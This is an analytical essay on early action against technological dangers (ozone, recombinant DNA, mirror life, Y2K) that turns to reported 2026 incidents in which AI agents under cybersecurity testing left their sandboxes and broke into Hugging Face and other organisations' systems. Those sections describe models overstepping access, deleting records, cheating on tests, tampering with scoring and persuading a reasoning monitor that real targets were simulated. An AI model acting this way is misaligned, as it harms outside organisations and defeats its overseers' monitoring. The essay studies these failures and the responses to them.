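People have sometimes held back a technology because of a warning, while most or all of the harm was still to come. These cases matter for AI because climate change and Covid-19 might suggest that societies act only once the damage has begun, and that preventing an AI catastrophe would require governments to do something they have hardly ever done. Three well-documented cases are the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and mirror life. They differ a good deal in how strong the warning was and how much people had to give up to heed it.

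### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They do not burn and react with almost nothing, which made them safe to handle. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained why this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

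Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops.

In 1974 the evidence that CFCs could destroy ozone consisted of laboratory chemistry, calculations and measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air. Nobody had observed a loss of ozone. Even so, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, the US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. But refrigerators and foam still used CFCs, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s.

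In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this hole, because modellers had overlooked how icy clouds in the polar winter speed up ozone destruction. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning because nobody had yet proved what caused it. It very likely made their governments more anxious all the same. Within weeks of the signing, scientists had proof that chlorine was responsible, and by 1992 governments had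 agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the American share of the cuts in CFCs would cost about $21 billion over the long run. It valued the benefit to Americans, mainly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country made cuts. By contrast, cutting carbon emissions rarely pays for a country acting alone. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them. It opposed regulation for a decade, then supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes.

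The action came too late to avoid all harm. The thinner ozone layer has caused some additional skin cancers, and a hole still opens over Antarctica every spring. But the ozone is coming back, and scientists expect it to recover around 2040 over most of the world, though not until around 2066 over Antarctica.

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two thirds of its ozone layer, and the summer sun in Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. A 2021 study found that the extra ultraviolet light would also have stunted plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon. Together with the warming from CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases, this would have made the planet about 2.5°C hotter by 2100. Both studies probably overstate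 what the treaty prevented, since people would have cut CFCs at some point as the damage grew. But CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so a late response would have left people living with the damage for generations.

### Recombinant DNA

The warning about recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) had much less evidence behind it. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many other laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

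In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, among them Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from tumour viruses. Nobody had fallen ill, and the signatories said their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

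The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines, amended many times, were still in use in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the paperwork for low-risk research.

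The main drawback of these precautions was delay. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security British laboratory in 1978. Meanwhile, the young company Genentech succeeded using DNA that chemists had made from scratch, which the rules restricted less.

The kinds of experiment that worried people in 1974 probably would not have caused the harm they feared. When NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the mice were far less likely to be infected than mice given the virus itself. NIH relaxed most of its rules over the next few years, and no known epidemic has come from this work in half a century. Watson later regretted signing the letter.

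Berg's group gave up only seven months of a few kinds of experiment to keep their options open, whereas an escaped bacterium would have been impossible to recall. The pause also had a clear end, because the organisers had already planned the meeting that would replace it with rules. A critic can answer that the rules lasted much longer than the pause, and that the evidence for relaxing them came from doing the experiments, as Wildavsky would have predicted.

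### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of them. Evolution couldn't produce one, since it would have to flip every molecule in a cell at once. But chemists can already make mirror versions of some large proteins and stretches of DNA, and biologists are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Anyone who managed to combine these methods could create mirror life.

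In December 2024, 38 scientists advised against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of them had regarded creating one as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that it would be dangerous. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, but it could still feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

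The usual ways of building resilience would help little against mirror bacteria. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but someone else could then remove that safeguard fairly easily, as people can remove safeguards from a published AI model. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and herd. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that only a few existing antibiotics would work even in people.

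One member of the American Association of Immunologists complained that the warning about mirror bacteria paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs available (AAI, 2025). Researchers can safely test part of this objection by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules without making a living organism. Adamala and colleagues recommend such studies, as well as developing ways to detect mirror bacteria in case prevention fails.

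Scientists gave up little by agreeing not to pursue mirror life. Mirror molecules may make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a mirror organism. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published alongside the warning, describes the field as minor and not heavily funded. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and that the scientists behind the warning think nobody is now pursuing it.

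Governments have begun to respond to the risk of mirror life. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation that nobody should ever create mirror organisms, and a British government commitment to work on reducing the risk. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) went further on 20 July by prohibiting federal funding for several kinds of research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists mirror life among the seven kinds. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

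The same policy shows the drawback of a broad rule. It covers all pathogens, and Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate in which Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks. Some scientists would draw one at making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that cells use to build proteins. Such a line would work like a warning level, but it would stop the work before the danger exists.

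Prevention began very early but is incomplete, because no government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September 2026, and a funding rule doesn't bind a private laboratory or another country. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the creation of mirror life ten to thirty years away. It will become easier in the meantime, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the UN's scientific advisers as warning that further progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. Scientists had raised the danger as early as 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China all funded work towards mirror life after that. The 2024 warning succeeded where the earlier one had not, probably because it included a detailed analysis and came from people who would have done the work.

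### How many alarms were false

These three cases were chosen because people acted early, so they can't show how often that happens. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies of late action on hazards such as radiation and asbestos, and examines when the first credible warning came and what regulators then did. The first warning about asbestos came in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. The report also includes CFCs, with a first warning in 1974. So the Agency considers even CFCs, the standard example of successful prevention, a case where people could have acted sooner.

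The editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. In the second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* identified 88 claimed cases in the literature, many of them from books by critics of regulation, including Wildavsky. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government had to have regulated the supposed risk, and later evidence had to show with high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both: an American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of corn against a blight that did little damage the next year.

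About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, cases where critics had considered only one of several risks, and cases where reducing one risk would have raised another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures only partly support that. Of the cases with a clear verdict, about 29 were real and 4 were false, so roughly one in eight of the alarms that critics had dismissed was false. If every unsettled case also proved false, the share would rise to about half. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out some harmful mistakes. Parents who refused the measles vaccine because of a discredited link to autism were reacting to a false alarm, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the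 vaccine. A ban can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would show it was unnecessary.

In early 1976 twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer warning of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. In terms of the timing condition, they judged R too large.

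About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December, after 107 reported cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The flu never came. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, and say the government learned a lot about making and testing vaccines. Stockpiling the vaccine instead would have avoided most of the harm, but the response would have been slower if the flu had returned.

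### Why successful prevention looks unnecessary

Officials could recognise the swine flu programme as a mistake because the disease did not appear anywhere, even among the 160 million unvaccinated Americans. Most preventive measures leave no unprotected group for comparison.

The Y2K problem is the best-known example. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so in 2000 a program might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Programmers had warned about this since at least the early 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. Estimates of the worldwide cost exceed $300 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The United States lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days, and a computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's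 syndrome. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

Italy and Russia did far less than the United States or Britain to prepare for the Y2K bug and had few serious failures, which gives sceptics of the preparations some evidence. But software companies had already repaired programs that they sold all over the world, and countries that prepared less also tended to depend less on computers. Some of the money spent on preparations was probably wasted, but nobody can say how much.

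A made-up example shows how this distorts the historical record. Suppose experts issue 20 warnings, 10 real and 10 false, and people act on half of each. The five real warnings that people ignore become famous disasters. Nothing happens in the other 15 cases, including the five where action prevented harm. Someone who looks only at outcomes sees five failures to prevent harm and 15 false alarms. This biases both the Agency's first volume, which collects the disasters, and the critics' lists of scares, in opposite directions.

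People recognise the Montreal Protocol as a success because they could measure the damage to the ozone layer as it grew and understood the chemistry well enough to model how the damage would progress. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will be able to prove that it would have been dangerous. Similarly, if companies slow AI development and no AI takeover follows, some people will say the slowdown wasted money, and it will be hard to prove them wrong.

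### Restraint without a disaster

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the claim that people never hold back from valuable technologies. Grace lists technologies that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include human cloning, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), geoengineering, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA research during its moratorium. Countries have also barely pursued the genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement among them, although it might make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies.

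Grace also doubts that the economic forces behind technology are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. If such a valuable drug could go undeveloped for eleven years with nobody trying to stop it, economic pressure may not be too strong for deliberate restraint to overcome.

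Grace's list shows that restraint is common, but not that it is wise. Its first example is an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Safety concerns were also not always the main reason for restraint. Hansen and Tickner attribute much of the decline of American nuclear power to its cost. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants.

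Grace argues that an AI that would probably kill its makers has no value to them, so developers who understood the danger would need no treaty to stop them, just as people need no treaty to stop them eating sand. But this depends on what developers believe, and they disagree about the danger. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent may still expect an enormous profit. The restraint Grace describes has also been weakest where rivals feared each other. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues persuaded scientists to withhold nuclear research that might have helped Germany, but the United States still built the bomb.

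### What made early action possible

The three cases share some conditions that would make it easier to act early against any danger. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions in 2026, but not the most important ones.

| Condition | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A few large producers | A small research field | Very few laboratories | Few at the frontier, more behind it |
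| Cheap substitutes | Yes, for most uses | Weakened bacteria | Chemical synthesis | Only for some uses |
| Little money at stake | Fairly little | Little in 1974 | Very little | No |
| Clear mechanism | Yes | No | Largely | In part |
| Visible first signs | From 1985 | No | No | Yes, but disputed |

People evidently did not need visible signs of harm before acting. Biologists acted without any on both recombinant DNA and mirror life, and several countries banned CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. A clear mechanism for the harm helped with ozone and mirror life, but Berg's group acted on recombinant DNA without one. In all three cases, though, people could get most of the benefit in another way, and nobody stood to lose a great deal of money. The danger of leaded petrol was much clearer, but a rich industry backed it. Public health experts objected in 1925, when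 ethanol could have done the same job, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

AI most clearly meets the conditions that mattered least in heading off earlier dangers. Models have deceived their testers, and researchers can explain how training on imperfect feedback might cause this, although they disagree about whether it leads to a loss of control. As with CFCs, the leading companies are few enough to negotiate together. But the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, so an agreement among today's leaders would cover a shrinking share of those able to build dangerous systems.

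The largest difference between the CFC and AI cases is money. The companies now calling for slower AI development earn billions from AI, whereas DuPont could give up CFCs and keep 98 per cent of its revenue. Weaker models are only a partial substitute, because they can do much of the work that people want from AI today but can't provide the scientific advances that developers expect from more capable models. The prospect of those advances is much of the reason developers are racing.

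Some dangers also require more complete restraint than others. Damage from CFCs depends on the world's total emissions, so the American spray-can ban helped even while other countries carried on. With mirror life, a single laboratory could undo everyone else's restraint, and the same may be true of a single AI developer. An agreement on AI would therefore have to include nearly everyone capable of building a dangerous system and let them check on each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed outside, and anyone with the right instruments can check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Large AI training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, but an outsider can't tell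 what the computers inside are doing by looking at the building.

DuPont's change of mind suggests one way around the problem of money. International limits on CFCs promised a market for its substitutes, and a company that leads in AI safety could similarly profit from a law that made its rivals catch up. Such companies therefore have a reason to support regulation, which also gives critics like Karpf a reason to distrust their motives. But DuPont's chemists already knew roughly how to replace CFCs, whereas nobody has a proven way to control a superintelligence.

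## Whether small AI failures come first and lead to correction

People may not need to foresee how an advanced AI will fail if weaker systems fail first, in ways that society can survive and learn from. Many AI researchers call such small failures warning shots. Christiano's 2022 argument for experimenting on weaker systems depends on them, and so does any plan to adapt to AI harms as they appear.

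A small failure leads to correction only if the damage is small enough to recover from, somebody notices it, people understand what caused it, and somebody with the power to change things acts on the lesson. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Events since then are the best evidence so far on whether these four conditions hold for AI.

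### How small the failures were

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack computer systems, and had removed some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they went to Hugging Face to get the test answers.

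Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

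Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and they attacked real systems.

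The damage was limited. In the case with the most serious effects, a Claude model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted some records. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal, but he argued that a group of similarly misaligned agents with greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. On this view, the agents did little harm because they were not yet able to do more, and the main concern is that they were willing to attack strangers' computers. He wanted every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

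Some critics think this puts the blame in the wrong place. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, writes that the "so-called rogue agents" do what they are programmed to do, and blames a greedy company and a government that did nothing to stop it. The evidence partly supports this. OpenAI described its models as fixated on solving the test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. But an agent without goals of its own can still do great harm if it disregards the people in the way of its task.

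A better objection to Amodei's claim is that it holds everything except capability constant. By the time agents are much more capable, companies may have trained them better and secured their tests more tightly, and defenders will also have better AI. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to help detect and stop the July attack. The claim is therefore about what happens if capabilities grow faster than alignment and security.

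### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own and had begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. The Decoder, a news site, reports that at least a week passed after the first bad behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to its technical report, which Axios summarised in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

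The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes an even earlier warning, which two employees emailed to executives months before the attack. They were worried about how the company was monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates staff concerns about security practices to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI employees had therefore noticed the weakness, but the people who could have fixed it put the release date first.

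Nobody at Anthropic had noticed that its models had attacked three organisations. Two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its statement. It began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It started the search on 23 July and found all three cases by the next day, so the evidence of the April attack had been in its files for about three months.

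The first search also missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August in a set of test records it had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious as the first four.

In the timing condition, D was about seven months for the January case, which is far too long if a capable system could do irreversible harm in less time. With Covid, most of the lost time was in R.

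Detection may improve, but AI systems will also become more persuasive. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its three original cases, the monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen worked reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried the company most. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the argument. People may therefore notice the less convincing failures while the more convincing ones stay hidden.

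By late September the number of known episodes was much larger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them, although not all were break-ins. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) adds that some involved government websites. The count probably rose partly because models were behaving worse and partly because people had finally started looking.

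### Whether anyone understood the cause

Anthropic first said, in July, that the cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research system, had stopped attacking once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September, after its researchers reran the models from various points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown pieces of that evidence without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. The newest model kept attacking in most of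 the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had seen milder forms of both before the break-ins and had published descriptions of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, had made excuses for fixing prices in a business test after earlier calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's checks before release did not predict anything this severe.

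Both companies suspect that reinforcement learning is partly to blame. Some of the practice tasks are so badly built that cheating is the easiest or only way to succeed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this idea, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real practice environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. It behaved worse than it had before that training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

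This shows that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5, and there is some evidence that it did not. When Anthropic reviewed its training records, it found examples of biased reasoning but no increase in them as training went on. It could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic had also known about the problem for some time. In February it discarded three days of training on one model because the model had begun gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its practice environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults. The company suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, though nobody can check this. It understood a likely cause in the spring, but July's findings still included a model attacking outside organisations.

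Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined about 1,300 records and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved during the attack. It excluded the safeguards that failed, the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, which together make up most of the information needed to judge whether it could happen again. METR has called for independent investigations into root causes. Its later agreement with Anthropic is broader, giving it eight weeks of access at first and allowing employees to share confidential information. In aviation, by contrast, a government agency investigates a crash and decides for itself what to examine.

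### What companies and governments did

The first measures came within days. OpenAI tightened controls on its computer systems, which slowed its research somewhat, and stopped using the internal research model involved in the attack. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. By 31 August it had introduced monitors that halt a test when a model tries to leave its environment, and had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks, with some of it still on hold. It had also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to accept new rules. Testers should check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is possible, tell the model explicitly what it may not do, and watch the test as it runs.

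OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and that Google and Meta had disclosed incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

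Both companies also agreed to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The evaluators can publish their findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

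The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. One clause asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a clear response to the summer's incidents.

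The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

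Trump's position kept changing. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*), and two weeks later he signed the Accord. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

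In September, around a state visit, the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government learn sooner of an incident in the other's country. It would not by itself make anyone respond, any more than WHO's alarm did in January 2020.

In November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay shows that people close to power in Beijing share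 the worry, but it is not a policy.

One response pushed in the opposite direction. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders broke competition law by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the regular meetings and common safety standards that the Accord asks of its signatories.

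### Did the small failures lead to correction?

A defender of adaptation can point to the speed of the response. Britain took about a century to ban asbestos after the first warning. After the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody, a competitor searched its own files within days, the companies had new monitors and testing rules within six weeks, and outside evaluators were at work within three months. OpenAI also gave up a planned release, although its executives had refused to delay their tests earlier in the year. Anthropic would probably not have found its own cases without OpenAI's disclosure.

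Newer models also show signs of improvement. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Someone who favours prevention can accept these facts and still think the correction was shallow. Most of the measures deal with where models run and who watches them. They would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which required an open internet connection, but they don't make the models less willing to do harm. Models that misbehave in 30 per cent of simulated cases are better than models that do so in 80 per cent, but they are still not safe. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they were right, so the test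 cannot show what they would do in a real network.

The companies also kept making their models more capable while they looked for the cause. OpenAI shelved one Astra model and released another within about two months. Anthropic has said that reducing this kind of cheating gets harder as models advance, and that alignment and security need to mature faster than capabilities do. Amodei argues for slowing down out of the same concern, and if he is right, even a quick correction can fall behind the growth in capabilities.

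The record so far supports the defender on containment and the critic on alignment. Companies learned within weeks to isolate and monitor their tests, much as airlines learn from a near miss, but they have not learned how to train a model that reliably refuses to harm strangers when a task seems to call for it. Containment provides most of the protection against today's systems. It would provide much less against a system that could defeat it, and the OpenAI models had already escaped one environment that their developers thought was isolated.

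### What real learning would look like

Fewer repeated failures would be the most direct sign of correction, but companies would have to count them carefully. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If the company ran ten times as many similar tests and the rate stayed the same, it should expect about 60. Similarly, even if models misbehaved in 30 per cent of the situations that provoke them instead of 80, incidents would rise once those situations became more than about 2.7 times as common. Better searching also finds more cases. A useful record would therefore report the rate as well as the total, and someone outside the company would search the same way each year.

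Companies will have identified why their models misbehave when they can predict the failures. Almost any explanation can sound plausible after the fact, and Anthropic's first one seemed plausible for at least about six weeks. A company that understood the cause could predict before release which of its models would ignore signs of real harm, and in what circumstances, and outside testers could check those predictions. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviours it found this summer, but admits that gaps like the one that let them through probably remain.

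Binding rules would show that governments had learned something too. They could require companies to report serious incidents, give independent investigators the right to choose what they examine, and let a regulator hold back a model whose developer cannot explain its failures. So far, legal pressure has come mainly from investigations into past events. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. These inquiries may lead to penalties, and fear of penalties may make executives more careful. But the Accord provides no penalty for an executive at one of the six companies who dismisses a warning like the one from OpenAI's two employees.

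## Whether control of AI, once lost, could be regained

After the break-ins of 2026, people still controlled the AI models and the networks those models had attacked. Losing that control to a more capable system would be a terminal harm only if people could never regain it.

Governments and researchers have started to plan for such an emergency. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The US research organisation RAND four times ran an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that participants wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before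 any real crisis.

### How much control people might lose

Chin and colleagues treat partial loss of control as common and often temporary. A driver who skids on a wet road may regain control and still arrive safely. In one of their AI cases, from December 2025, an agent at Amazon deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon restored the service because the agent had no power over the engineers who repaired it.

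Recovery from a partial loss of control depends on somebody at a higher level still having control. A long record of such recoveries is therefore little evidence that people could regain control of a system able to overpower those who would normally step in. Chin and colleagues add that some losses become permanent and spread to higher levels, as when a skid ends in a fatal crash. People can also make matters worse by overreacting. If a government sent troops to replace an AI border-monitoring system that had become unreliable, the neighbouring country might mistake this for an attack.

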